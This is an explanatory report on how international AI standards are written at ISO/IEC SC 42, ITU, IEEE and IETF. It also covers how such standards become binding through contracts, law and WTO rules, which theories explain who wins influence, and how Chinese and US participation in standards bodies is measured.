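# Who sets international AI standards: the effect of alliances, export markets and the movement of researchers

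## What is an international AI standard, and how is one written?

An international AI standard is a published document, agreed by consensus in a body open to many countries, that sets out how AI systems should be described, tested, managed or connected. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Three organisations in Geneva publish most of the documents called "international standards". The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has 170 national standards bodies as members. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology and has members in nearly as many countries. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency with 194 member states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations. These figures come from ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards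 Summit* (2025).

ISO and IEC do most of their AI work in a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which was set up in 2017 and first met in April 2018. SC 42 writes general AI standards and advises other committees, such as those for medical equipment and road vehicles, on AI in their fields. Governments and companies compete over what these documents contain, and the procedure for writing them determines when they can argue for what they want.

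### Standards, laws, norms and de facto standards

In everyday use, "standard" covers several things that work differently. A law comes from a legislature or a treaty, and a state enforces it. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct, whether written or unwritten. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping stated a norm in November 2024 when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. No court can enforce that norm, and no engineer can test a product against it. A de facto standard spreads because many people use the product it came with. For example, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a format for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, in November 2024, and its competitors OpenAI and Google adopted it within months without a vote in any committee.

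Standards bodies sometimes issue norms themselves. On 2 December 2025 ISO, IEC and ITU jointly published the Seoul Statement, which opens by recognising "the value of international standards in advancing AI" (ITU, *Seoul Statement*, 2025). The three bodies committed to bring the social side of technology into standards work, study how standards and human rights affect each other, widen the community that writes and applies AI standards, and work with companies on training and skills. None of these commitments is a specification. In *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit*, the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that works on free expression and privacy in the technology industry, welcomed the statement as a first step and said it still had to be turned into actual standards. In remarks published as *AI Standards Summit Opening Plenary*, the Council of Europe's speaker described its treaty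 on AI and human rights as a legal and ethical foundation on which standards may rest, which would leave law to decide which rights count and standards to supply the engineering detail.

### What AI standards do

Some standards define terms. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, covers "AI system", "machine learning" and many others. Later standards use its definitions, so if it defined "AI system" narrowly, every standard using that definition would exclude older statistical software. Most ISO standards cost money, but in April 2023 SC 42 backed a request to make this one free.

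Others deal with management and risk. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, records and internal audits an organisation uses to manage its AI work. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. The certificate is evidence about procedures, since the standard sets no minimum level of accuracy or safety for a model. ISO/IEC 23894, also from 2023, offers guidance on finding and treating AI risks and follows ISO's general risk standard, ISO 31000. It contains recommendations rather than requirements, so organisations cannot be certified against it.

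Testing standards describe how to measure a property. ISO/IEC 24029-2 covers the use of formal methods (mathematical proof techniques) to check whether a neural network's output stays stable when its input changes slightly. Another SC 42 document covers how to measure how well a system sorts items into classes. Both are better suited to classification tasks with known right answers than to general-purpose chatbots.

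Interface standards specify formats and protocols so that products from different makers work together. SC 42's programme has few of these. Internet protocols mostly come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), telecommunications interfaces from ITU and industry groups, and many of the newest AI interfaces from companies that publish their own.

### One proposal through ISO and IEC

ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard for AI, took just over four years to develop. SC 42 set up an advisory group on a possible standard in Tokyo in October 2019. It approved a justification study, an extra step for management system standards, in April 2020, then approved the project plan and gave the work to its Working Group 1 in October 2020 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). The standard appeared in December 2023, thirty-eight months after the project plan was approved.

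A proposal filed now falls under a new edition of the common rulebook, the *Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), which has applied since 5 October 2026. This edition replaces the separate supplements that ISO, IEC and their joint committee used to keep. ISO (2026) announced the change to its committees in May.

The process starts with a new work item proposal, which can come from a national body, a committee or its secretariat, the management boards or chief executives of ISO and IEC, or certain outside organisations. Each participating country has one national body on a joint committee, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) for the United States or the Standardization Administration of China. A company cannot file a proposal itself, so it has to persuade its national body or another eligible proposer to file one. The proposer nominates a project leader and should supply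 a first working draft, or at least an outline of one.

The committee's "participating" members, or P-members, then vote on the proposal by correspondence, normally over twelve weeks. P-members are the national bodies that have undertaken to vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings. Observers may comment but not vote at this stage. Each country has one vote, regardless of its size or how many engineers it sends. The proposal needs a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting, not counting abstentions or "no" votes without a stated reason. At least five of the P-members that voted yes must also name experts to do the work, or four if the committee has sixteen or fewer P-members.

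A working group then drafts the standard. National bodies appoint its experts, who act in a personal capacity and not as national delegates. The experts' employers, most of which are companies, pay their wages; ISO and IEC do not. A convenor leads the group, a project leader manages the document, and the group proceeds by consensus. Outside organisations with "category A" liaison status may also send experts, comment on drafts and propose new work, but they have no vote. SC 42's page at ISO lists the European Commission, the OECD, the World Trade Organization and MLCommons (an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks) among the organisations with this status.

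When the group agrees on a text, the secretariat circulates it as a committee draft, for eight weeks by default and sixteen at most. National bodies send comments, and the committee has to respond to every one. New drafts follow until the chair judges that there is consensus, which doesn't require unanimity but does require that no important group with a stake in the standard maintains its opposition on a matter of substance. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection amounts to "sustained opposition", must try in good faith to resolve it, and may go ahead if that fails. The losing side can appeal.

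The enquiry vote comes next and is the main hurdle. All national bodies, including those outside the committee, may vote within a twelve-week period. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Suppose thirty P-members vote and nobody else does. With twenty votes in favour and ten against, the draft meets the two-thirds rule but fails because a third of all votes are negative. Eight votes against would be enough to stop it. If ten other countries also vote, all in favour, ten votes against are exactly a quarter of the forty cast, and the draft passes.

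Microsoft's document format Office Open XML failed to meet either voting limit in September 2007, when ISO reported 53% of P-members' votes in favour and 26% of all votes against. A revised text passed the following year.

A draft that passes without needing technical changes goes straight to publication. If the committee makes technical changes, it normally issues a final draft for a six-week vote under the same thresholds. In that vote, national bodies can accept or reject the text but cannot change its technical content. ISO and IEC then publish the standard within six weeks.

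### ITU, IEEE and IETF

At ITU, only states can vote, and companies join as "sector members". Its standards arm, ITU-T, develops standards, called Recommendations, in study groups. These groups work from contributions, which are written proposals for new or changed text. A member company can submit a contribution directly, whereas at ISO it would have to go through a national body or a liaison organisation.

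ITU-T approves its texts by two routes. The traditional one applies to subjects with policy or regulatory implications. Under ITU's *Resolution 1* (2022), the secretariat first asks member states whether the study group may consider approving a text at its meeting, and at least 70% of those that reply must agree. If none reply, the study group may also proceed. At the meeting, any one member state can block the text by opposing it.

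Most technical standards take the "alternative" route. Once the study group agrees that a text is mature, members have four weeks to comment in a "last call". If nobody raises anything beyond typing errors, the text is approved. Otherwise, experts revise it and a three-week review follows. Any remaining dispute goes to a study group meeting. Under the rules in ITU's *Report of the second meeting of the Telecommunication Standardization Advisory Group* (2023), the text still passes at that meeting if no more than one member state present opposes it. The January 2024 edition of those rules (ITU, 2024) leaves the process unchanged. However, a state that is alone in opposing a text can declare at the meeting that it has policy or regulatory implications. This can move the text to the traditional route, where one state's objection is enough to block it.

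Approval by the alternative route takes two months on average, according to ITU's *Standards approval*. ITU measures this from when the experts finish drafting, so the figure is not comparable with the thirty-eight months ISO/IEC 42001 took.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association. The participants in many of its projects are individuals, though in some projects companies hold the votes. To pass, a ballot needs responses from 75% of the voting group and approval from 75% of those who vote yes or no. The IEEE's AI-related work includes a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems.

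The IETF, which maintains the internet's core protocols, has no formal membership or national delegations. Anyone can join a mailing list and take part in the discussion. Working group chairs judge whether a text has "rough consensus" rather than counting votes, and a steering group gives final approval. People can therefore take part without going through a national body, though employers still have a role because someone has to pay for participants' time. In 2025 the IETF began work on a way for websites to state whether AI developers may use their content.

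### How a voluntary text comes to bind

A standard most often becomes compulsory through a contract. A bank or ministry buying AI software can make an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate a condition of the tender, and a supplier without one loses the sale. Once the requirement is in the signed contract, a supplier that fails to meet it is in breach of contract. A large buyer can therefore make a standard compulsory for its suppliers without legislation.

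Legislators can also write a standard into law. They may require companies to follow it, or they may accept following it as evidence of compliance while letting companies comply in other ways. Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, took the second approach by naming ISO/IEC 42001 as one of the frameworks for judging whether a company's risk programme is reasonable. European harmonised standards work similarly under the EU AI Act.

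International trade law also pushes governments to follow international standards. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), which binds all members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), distinguishes standards, which are voluntary, from technical regulations, which are mandatory. Article 2.4 requires governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards that exist or are about to be completed, unless those standards would be an ineffective or inappropriate means to a legitimate aim. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation follows the international standard and pursues certain aims, such as safety, WTO judges presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade until a complainant proves otherwise.

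This rule can be enforced, as a dispute over sardines showed. European law reserved the name "sardines" for one species, while an international food standard allowed other species to use the name with a qualifying word. Peru complained that the European law shut out its exports, and in 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the law breached Article 2.4.

The agreement does not list approved standards bodies. Instead, a WTO committee has set six principles for making international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to developing countries. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body refused to treat a separate agreement as an international standard because new countries could join only by invitation. A closed group of like-minded states that wrote its own AI specifications could face the same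 objection. ISO and IEC say their own procedures safeguard the six principles.

It is uncertain how far the TBT rule applies to AI. The agreement covers goods, so it clearly applies to a medical scanner or a car with AI inside, but a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service. Under the WTO's services agreement, judges need only take account of international standards when they assess certain domestic rules. The TBT Agreement also does not require any country to regulate AI.

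### What a participant can control

A participant has more influence over a committee's agenda than over its decisions, where it casts one vote among dozens. A subject gets a standard only if someone proposes it, and the proposer also drafts the scope. Widening that scope later takes another two-thirds vote. Opening a project requires other countries to contribute experts as well as votes, so a government or company cannot do it alone, however strong its engineers are.

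The rules let the working group rewrite all of the first draft. But for each change, somebody has to notice the problem, write a comment, propose other wording and defend it in a meeting, so passages that nobody has time to contest tend to survive. Text is even harder to change on the route for existing documents. A committee member or an approved outside consortium can offer a finished specification for adoption, and after a four-week preliminary ballot it goes directly to the enquiry vote. If comments show that the text needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends, or the document returns to the ordinary process if the submitter has allowed for that. National bodies therefore have a choice close to yes or no. Office Open XML entered the process through an older version of this route.

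The chair partly controls the timing, and can shorten the vote on a proposal to eight weeks, lengthen the comment period, or skip the committee draft if the experts already agree. The chair has no vote. The chair, secretariat, convenor and project leader must all set aside any national position, but they still decide when a text is ready.

Opponents can also take advantage of the schedule. Two P-members that disagree with the secretariat's plan to move a committee draft forward can force a discussion at a meeting. ISO and IEC now cancel any project that has not reached the enquiry vote within thirty months or the final approval stage within thirty-six, with a single extension of up to a year for a planned standard. A minority too small to vote down a text may therefore still defeat it by delaying it past a deadline. Timing matters outside the committee too. Article 2.4 applies from the start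 if a standard is finished, or nearly so, before a government drafts its regulation. By the time a later standard comes out, national rules are already in force and companies have paid to comply with them.

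## Why do states and companies compete to write standards, and what should decide who wins?

A common standard benefits everyone who uses it, but some more than others. A company whose product already meets the standard doesn't have to change anything, while its competitors have to redesign theirs and may owe it patent fees. Each company therefore prefers a common standard to separate ones, but wants it to match its own design. The main theories differ over what decides whose design wins: national power, early and well-organised participation, agreement among the largest markets, or the influence of one strictly regulated market.

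### What each side stands to gain

When fire destroyed much of Baltimore in the early twentieth century, crews came from as far away as New York, but many could only watch because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, use the fire to show the harm that the lack of a common standard can do. Without a common standard, a company selling abroad also has to find out each country's rules, adapt its products and prove that they comply, as Klotz (2023) explains in *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation?* An international standard can spare it much of that repetition. Nand Mulchandani, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, makes the same argument about AI, saying that it needs uniform industry standards to scale, according to Zhu (2026) in *Calls grow for cooperation on AI safety guardrails*,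 an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily.

Adopting a common standard means somebody has to switch. Electrical plugs still differ between countries, even those with the same household voltage, because a common design would require hundreds of millions of adapters and eventually new sockets in many countries. A company therefore wants the standard to be as close as possible to what it already makes. As Klotz points out, this lowers its own costs and raises its competitors', and governments share the interest because they represent their national industries.

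Patents give companies another reason to compete over standards. If a standard requires a patented invention, the patent's owner can charge everyone who makes a compliant product. Qualcomm earns large sums this way from wireless technology, and Axios expected AI standards to bring similar rewards in *The global race between China and U.S. to set the rules for AI* (2019). Royalties also give those who pay them a reason to develop their own standards. China developed its own third-generation mobile standard, TD-SCDMA, partly because its companies were paying to use foreign technology, according to Baron and Kanevskaia in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*.

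Governments also have their own reasons to compete. Clingendael, a Dutch research institute, notes that buyers can become dependent on a supplier's technology for years, and that whoever developed a technology knows its weak points best. A government may also want standards that fit its idea of how the state should treat citizens. In May 2026 China's vice minister of science and technology told a United Nations meeting about the country's role in shaping UN frameworks for building and using AI. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) treat the speech as part of a wider diplomatic campaign that China is running while AI norms are still unsettled.

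### A worked example

In the game that theorists call the "battle of the sexes", two players want to coordinate but disagree about how. The name comes from the example of a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Suppose two blocs, A and B, each have their own AI standard. The payoffs below are illustrative.

| | B uses A's standard | B uses B's standard |
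|---|---|---|
| **A uses A's standard** | A gets 10, B gets 7 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |
| **A uses B's standard** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 7, B gets 10 |

An outcome is stable (a "Nash equilibrium") if neither bloc can do better by changing its choice alone. When both use A's standard, B would lose by returning to its own (its payoff would drop from 7 to 4), and A would lose by switching to B's (10 to 0). Both using B's standard is stable for the same reason. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, and the payoffs don't determine which will occur.

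This gives both blocs a reason to hurry. If A has already built its standard into its products and cannot easily switch, B's best reply is to adopt it, and A gets 10 instead of 7.

Now suppose A's companies sell AI systems to many other countries, and those countries use A's standard as a result. A can then do more business without B, so its payoff when each bloc keeps its own standard rises from 4 to 8. B's standard is no longer stable as the common one, because A would get 7 by staying with it and 8 by switching to its own. A now prefers its own standard whatever B does, so B adopts it too, which gives B 7 instead of 4. If A's payoff had risen only to 6, either standard would still have been stable as the common one. Whether real AI exports have an effect this large is an empirical question.

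If B also builds up export markets and its payoff from going alone rises to 8, neither bloc will accept the other's standard, because each gets 8 with its own and would get 7 by switching. The result is two standards and a combined payoff of 16, when a common standard would give 17. A could still persuade B to adopt its standard by offering something worth between 1 and 2, such as lower royalties or support on another standard. Both would then end up with more than 8.

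Real negotiators have more than two texts to choose from, and they make offers over time without knowing the minimum the other side would accept. For these reasons, Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that no two-by-two game represents bargaining well. He also shows that the prospect of a long future together can make agreement harder to reach, although theorists had usually expected it to help.

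The original payoffs illustrate why, if they are read as yearly amounts. B can accept A's standard now and get 7 a year, or hold out for a year at 4, hoping that A gives way and B then gets 10 a year. B loses 3 once by holding out, and gains 3 in every later year if it succeeds. It needs a better than even chance of success if the standard will last two more years after that, but only a better than one in twenty chance if it will last twenty. A can make the same calculation, so both may hold out for a long time over a standard they expect to keep.

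### National power

The political scientist Stephen Krasner argues in *Global Communications and National Power* that power determines which of the possible agreements states reach. He studied broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and satellite remote sensing. In economics, the "Pareto frontier" is the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and both common standards in the original example lie on it. In Krasner's account, states readily see that they should reach the frontier, but they disagree about which point on it to choose. States agreed on rules for the radio spectrum, where no state could settle the matter alone, and the rules changed as the states' relative power changed. No common regime formed for remote sensing, where power was lopsided and states disagreed on basic principles.

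For AI, this implies that standards should favour the United States and China, and that their content should shift if one of the two pulls ahead. A state strong enough to do without the others may also not bother with a common standard. Evidence against the theory would include repeated wins by a weaker country on standards that cost stronger countries money, or standards that stayed the same through a large shift in capabilities. But "power" must be defined beforehand, for example as market size or computing capacity, because otherwise anyone could call the winner powerful afterwards and the theory would fit every result.

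### Early, organised participation

Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe's *Setting International Standards* (2003) introduced the theory that influence over standards depends on how well a country's own institutions fit the international body, rather than simply on national power. ISO and IEC settle the scope of a standard early and expect each country to present one position, so a company does well if it hears about a proposal early and its country agrees on one.

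European countries usually have a single national standards body, organised much like ISO, which passes information to companies and combines their views. The United States has several hundred competing organisations, which sell their own standards and reserve news of international projects for paying members.

To test this, Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom in 2001 and 2002, and received 1,385 responses. They reason that if power decided the outcome, American and European companies should fare about equally, since the two economies were evenly matched. But American companies found more often than European ones that a new international proposal differed from what they already did. By the public enquiry, the last point at which a company could still change the text, 83% of European companies typically knew about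 a coming standard that affected them, compared with under 70% of American ones. Few companies in either group often asked their government to step in.

Financial reporting provides a stronger test because the institutions there are reversed. American bodies are unified and European ones are not, and American interests tend to prevail, according to the pair's summary in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011). The two sides' overall power is the same in both fields, so it cannot easily explain opposite results.

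The theory has less support when applied to AI. The survey covered chemicals, plastics, medical devices, petroleum and steel before China was a major participant, and it relied on companies' own accounts of their success. It also covered product standards but not management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001. The claim that states play little part is doubtful even at ISO. *The Politics of International Standardization*, a dissertation based on a new database of ISO's work, finds that political, economic and strategic factors drive the process.

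If Mattli and Büthe are right, European countries and China, where one state administration coordinates standards work, should have more influence over AI standards than their AI companies' technical position would suggest, and the United States should have less. The theory would be less plausible if American participants arrived late and divided but still got their wording into the final texts, or if a country sent many experts from the start, with an agreed position, and committees adopted little of what it proposed.

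### Agreement among large markets

Daniel Drezner, another political scientist, returns the focus to governments, particularly those that regulate large markets. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2007), he calls agreement among these governments "necessary and sufficient" for effective global rules. When he wrote, they were the United States and the European Union. China's market is now large enough that its government belongs in this group.

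*Drezner muffs internet governance* (Internet Governance Project, 2007) summarises the four outcomes in Drezner's theory. If the large markets agree and nobody else objects strongly, the result is a single set of working rules. If they agree but other countries resist, the large markets move to a smaller body to write "club" standards. If they disagree and each has a group of allies, rival standards appear. If they disagree and everyone else is divided too, governments sign "sham" standards that nobody can enforce.

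Drezner's example of rivalry is genetically modified crops. Farmers, biotechnology companies and consumer groups had invested heavily in the existing rules and could not easily leave the business. Neither the United States nor the European Union gave way, and other countries split between the two systems. Drezner argues that smaller states have some effect on the process but hardly any on the outcome, because a government with a large market can take the matter to another organisation if it loses in one. On this view, a coalition that won a majority at the ITU would gain little if the governments with large markets stayed away.

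If the theory holds for AI, we should expect common standards where they require little change at home, such as on definitions, and rival or empty standards on surveillance or political speech. It would contradict the theory if companies actually followed a single standard in the US, the EU and China on a subject where the three openly disagreed. It would also contradict the theory if all three agreed on rules but failed to produce ones that worked.

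### One large, strict market

Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, describes exactly such a case. She argues that the EU can set global rules without anyone's agreement, through what she calls the Brussels Effect, and gives five conditions for it:

- The jurisdiction has a large market, which foreign companies cannot afford to leave.
- It has regulators with the expertise and legal powers to enforce its rules.
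- It chooses strict rules.
- It regulates something that cannot move away, such as sales to consumers. (Capital, by contrast, can go elsewhere.)
- Companies find it cheaper or easier to make one version of a product for the whole world than a separate one for each market.

When all five conditions hold, companies follow the strict rule everywhere, even in countries whose laws have not changed. This is the "de facto" effect. Some companies then lobby their own governments to adopt the rule, so that domestic competitors that do not export face the same costs. If the governments adopt it, the effect becomes "de jure".

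Bradford contrasts her view with Drezner's. He expects rival standards when two large markets disagree, while she expects the stricter market's standard to prevail. In her account, a country that wants looser rules gains nothing by competing, because it could override a strict rule only with a stricter one, which it would want even less.

The two theories give different predictions only when the last condition holds. If companies can cheaply sell one version in Europe and another elsewhere, Bradford's theory also allows for separate versions. A developer can quickly switch a feature off for European users, but training a second large model to satisfy one region is expensive. Bradford's theory therefore predicts that European rules will have more influence on how developers train a model than on what a chatbot shows its users. Separate European versions of a feature would show only that the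 effect has limits. Stronger evidence against the theory would be companies following laxer rules outside Europe even where all five conditions held. The EU's AI Act offers a chance to look for such cases.

Bradford's theory also doesn't explain who writes the technical detail. Even when a law spreads through the market, a committee may write the standards that spell out how to comply. The advantages Mattli and Büthe describe, early information and a single position, still apply there.

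### How AI differs from telecommunications

Much of the concern about AI standards draws on the example of mobile networks, where a phone that does not follow the network's standard cannot make a call. AI models do not need to match in this way, so a hospital in Brazil can use an American model for one task and a Chinese one for another. A company can also hold certificates under two management standards. It has to pay for two audits, but its product works in both markets.

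For management standards, the payoff from keeping separate standards is higher than the 4 in the example, which weakens the pressure to agree. But the side that adopts the other's standard also has lower adjustment costs, so its payoff may be higher than 7. Two management standards would be stable only if duplicating the paperwork cost each bloc less than changing its procedures to suit the other. For many companies, duplication might not cost less, since most requirements are similar wherever the standard was written.

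Patents probably matter less as well. A requirement to audit a system or document its training data seems unlikely to force anyone to use a patented invention. Royalties are more plausible near telecommunications, such as in AI-based video compression or AI inside mobile networks. The rewards that Axios predicted in 2019 depend on standards of that type, but most of SC 42's programme consists of other kinds.

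Interfaces are the main exception. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by using other software, so they need a common format for reaching tools and data. The format becomes more useful as more developers adopt it, which restores the pressure towards one standard and favours whoever releases a workable specification first, as Anthropic did with the Model Context Protocol.

Companies may therefore want different things from different AI standards. *Crafting an AI Compass* (Canayaz and Wang, 2024) finds that standards for machine-learning methods and data exchange encourage corporate investment, while frameworks on privacy and social effects discourage it. A company that expects to lose from a framework may prefer to have none, an option the two-bloc example leaves out.

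States divide along similar lines. *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting* (2023) reports that technical experts from the United States and China readily work together on technical AI standards, whereas governments are much less willing to agree on ethical ones. The study attributes the difference to who belongs to each organisation, what it discusses and what kind of game its members are playing, but describes its evidence as preliminary. This fits Drezner's theory reasonably well, since a government may have to give up much more to accept a limit on surveillance than to accept a common measure of accuracy.

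Agreeing on a text also settles less in AI than in telecommunications. Fearon separates bargaining over terms from enforcing them afterwards. A telecommunications interface standard largely enforces itself, because a product that departs from it will not connect. A company that adopts an AI testing standard but tests carelessly saves money, and its customers may not notice for years. Two blocs could therefore adopt the same testing standard and still apply it quite differently.

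## Who writes AI standards now, and how can influence be measured?

The theories in the previous section predict different winners, so testing them requires a measure of influence. Most researchers count the leadership posts a country holds or the proposals it submits. China had very few of either around 2000, but by the early 2020s it ranked first in both at ITU-T and third in leadership posts at ISO. It is much harder to find out whose wording ends up in the standards and who follows them.

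### Posts and proposals in all fields

ISO's main leadership posts are committee secretariats and working-group convenorships. China held 21 of these posts in 1998 and 373 in 2023, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024). By then only Germany and the United States held more, but members of the OECD, mostly rich democracies, still held 84% of the posts. Other non-OECD countries held 4.5%, which leaves about 11.5% for China. At the IEC, China went from six secretariats in 2012 to 15 in 2024, when Germany had 38 and the United States 27.

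The change at ITU-T was greater. Klotz collected 49,076 contributions made between 2000 and 2022 and found that China's share rose from about 4% in 2002 to 31% in 2010 and 55% in 2021. Over the whole period, 78 Chinese organisations submitted 35% of the contributions, while 132 US organisations submitted only 9%. Five Chinese companies, including Huawei and ZTE, submitted almost a quarter of all contributions. These figures describe telecommunications far more than AI, since the largest share of contributions went to the study group on transport and home networks.

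Leadership at ITU-T changed in the same direction. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards work, compared the posts each country held in 2001–2004 and 2017–2020. Its count includes rapporteurs, who lead work on a single topic, or "Question", within a study group. *A New “Great Game”?* (2022) provides a comparable series for ISO. The US Congress ordered the study from Exovera, which belongs to an American defence contractor.

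| Posts | China | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO secretariats, December 2012 | 51 | 119 | Exovera |
| ISO secretariats, July 2022 | 76 | 92 | Exovera |
| ITU-T chairs and vice-chairs, 2001–2004 | 1 | 22 | SESEC |
| ITU-T chairs and vice-chairs, 2017–2020 | 25 | 5 | SESEC |
| ITU-T rapporteurs, 2001–2004 | 3 | 60 | SESEC |
| ITU-T rapporteurs, 2017–2020 | 89 | 16 | SESEC |

SESEC gives only "Chinese Media" as its source, so its exact numbers may be unreliable. But Exovera's own count supports the general picture, with a Chinese rapporteur or associate rapporteur on 56 of ITU-T's 81 Questions in the 2017–2021 work period.

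### Who runs SC 42

The United States holds the secretariat of SC 42, the main AI committee, through ANSI. ISO lists Wael Diab as chair until the end of 2027. When the committee first met in 2018, Diab was a senior director at Huawei, working in the United States. The American secretariat therefore worked with a chair employed by a Chinese company, which a table of posts by country would not show.

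The early convenors of SC 42's five working groups came from Canada (foundational standards), the United States (data), Ireland (trustworthiness), Japan (use cases and applications) and China (computational approaches). By December 2025 Chinese experts led both the data group and the computational group, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). China did not lead Working Group 1, which wrote ISO/IEC 42001.

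China also sends many people. 王 and 曹 (2026), in *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案*, reported for the state broadcaster that Chinese officials count almost 400 Chinese experts in ISO and IEC work on AI, and 155 registrations across all of SC 42's working groups. The Chinese term for the second figure refers to registrations rather than people, so an expert in two groups may be counted twice. The extra experts give China no extra votes, but they allow it to comment on more drafts and attend more meetings.

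### China's 78 standards

On 24 November 2026, China's State Administration for Market Regulation announced that the country had "spearheaded the development of 78 international standards" on AI, according to the English version of Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). The Chinese reports describe something looser than 78 published standards with Chinese authors.

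The 78 standards consist of 29 general ones and 49 for particular industries, all at ISO and IEC. For the general standards, *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准* (王, 2026) uses the verb *qiantou yanzhi* (牵头研制), meaning to take the lead in researching and drafting. At ISO that would normally mean proposing the project or supplying its project leader, though the regulator did not define the term. According to the same report, the regulator coordinated 15 Chinese technical bodies, which "led and promoted" the work on the industry standards. Another report of the same press conference, *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026), uses only "promoted" for these 49.

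The figure also includes unfinished work. One of the officials' examples, on AI models for running smart cities, has experts from 16 countries but has only just become an approved project. Published examples include two standards on smart water management and the first part of a series on using AI to predict faults in industrial equipment (predictive maintenance).

SC 42's own programme gives more detail. As of December 2025, SESEC listed six published documents there that Chinese experts had led:

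- Two are full international standards, on data quality (ISO/IEC 5259-4) and on the architecture of "knowledge engineering" systems (ISO/IEC 5392).
- Two are technical specifications, a form that committees use when a subject is still developing. They cover how people can control automated AI systems and how to measure the performance of classifiers.
- Two are technical reports, which provide information and contain no requirements. They cover computing devices for machine learning and the main computational approaches to AI.

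Together with the maintenance and water standards, that makes nine published documents. If the regulator counted all nine, at least nine of the 78 have been published. The number is probably higher, because SESEC's list is almost a year old and most of the industry standards belong to other committees. SESEC also listed five unfinished projects in SC 42. One of them revises the published specification on classifiers, so a count of projects could include the same subject twice.

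The announcement is good evidence that China starts and staffs many projects, but much weaker evidence of who writes the standards, since a project leader manages a text that experts from other countries can rewrite. A fairer comparison would need the same count for the United States, Germany or Japan, using the same definition of "led".

### What counts of posts and proposals miss

A count of posts treats them all as equal, so the secretariat of a committee on pipe fittings counts as much as that of SC 42. It also misses the influence of people who hold no post. Exovera found that Chinese participants held no leadership posts in the relevant working groups but wrote ISO/IEC 30141, the reference architecture for the "internet of things" (everyday objects with network connections). Other standards in that field build on this document.

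Influence is also hard to measure by nationality. The United States Studies Centre points out that one American company with offices in several countries can pay for experts in each of those countries' delegations. ITU classifies companies by the location of their headquarters, so it counts Futurewei, Huawei's American subsidiary, as a US member. A count by employer would be at least as useful as one by country, but ISO and IEC do not publish the data needed for one.

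Proposals are an even less reliable measure, because members can submit as many as they like. An ITU contribution can be a complete draft standard, a comment or a correction, and each counts as one. Chinese local governments pay companies to take part in standards work, with higher rates for international bodies, and some officials encourage companies to split their submissions, according to Exovera. Participants have complained of many low-quality Chinese proposals that address no real problem. China's official plans also set numerical targets, such as the 2024 guidelines' goal of participating in at least 20 international AI standards by 2026. Some of the increase in Chinese activity is therefore probably a response to these payments and targets, and would raise the counts even if Chinese influence had not changed.

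The choice of denominator can also change the result. ITU-T had 2,766 work items between 2017 and 2022, and Chinese organisations were "supporting members" of 646. That is 23% of all items, but 65% of the 992 that listed any supporting member. Both percentages are correct, so a writer could make China look marginal or dominant by reporting only one of them.

Different measures of influence can put different countries ahead, even on a single topic. In Exovera's study, ITU-T's Question on transport networks for 5G received 374 contributions from China and 134 from the United States between 2017 and 2021. But both rapporteurs were American, and Americans edited 31 of the 70 work items, while Chinese editors handled 14. Exovera could not tell which country got more of what it wanted.

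To measure influence on a standard, researchers would have to compare the proposals with the adopted text, which outsiders mostly cannot do. ISO does not publish who wrote or edited its standards. ITU publishes the names of editors and supporters while work is under way but removes them from the finished Recommendation. Only ITU members can read the full contributions. Experts who attend the meetings can trace wording from proposal to standard, but everyone else has to rely on interviews and scattered records.

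### Does China have too much influence?

Exovera found overall that most industry experts considered the rules of ISO and IEC strong enough to stop any one country from systematically exerting outsized influence, with ITU-T as the exception. This is partly because ITU-T, unlike ISO, has posts that countries can get without competing. Each ITU-T study group has five or more vice-chairs, so almost any interested country can get one, and work items can have unlimited editors. China was much less dominant in the ITU-T posts that countries had to compete for, holding only one of the eleven study group chairs in 2022–2024.

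Numbers have not always brought China success at ITU-T either. In 2019 Huawei and its partners proposed "New IP", a redesign of the internet's basic protocols, and used a study of future networks to promote it. The United States and others organised against it and blocked it. Chinese participants had more success with definitions and overview documents for smart cities, where opposition was less organised.

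Exovera's conclusion about ISO and IEC rests largely on the opinions of people in industry, who may not notice gradual changes. It also dates from August 2022, before ChatGPT and most of the current work on generative AI. Exovera recommended closely monitoring committees that handle emerging technologies.

The United States Studies Centre compared each country's leadership posts at ISO and IEC with its technical output, measured by patents in force and by articles in science and engineering journals. By both measures, China has fewer posts than its output would suggest, while Germany, France and the United Kingdom have more. The United States, Japan and South Korea also have fewer posts than their patents would suggest.

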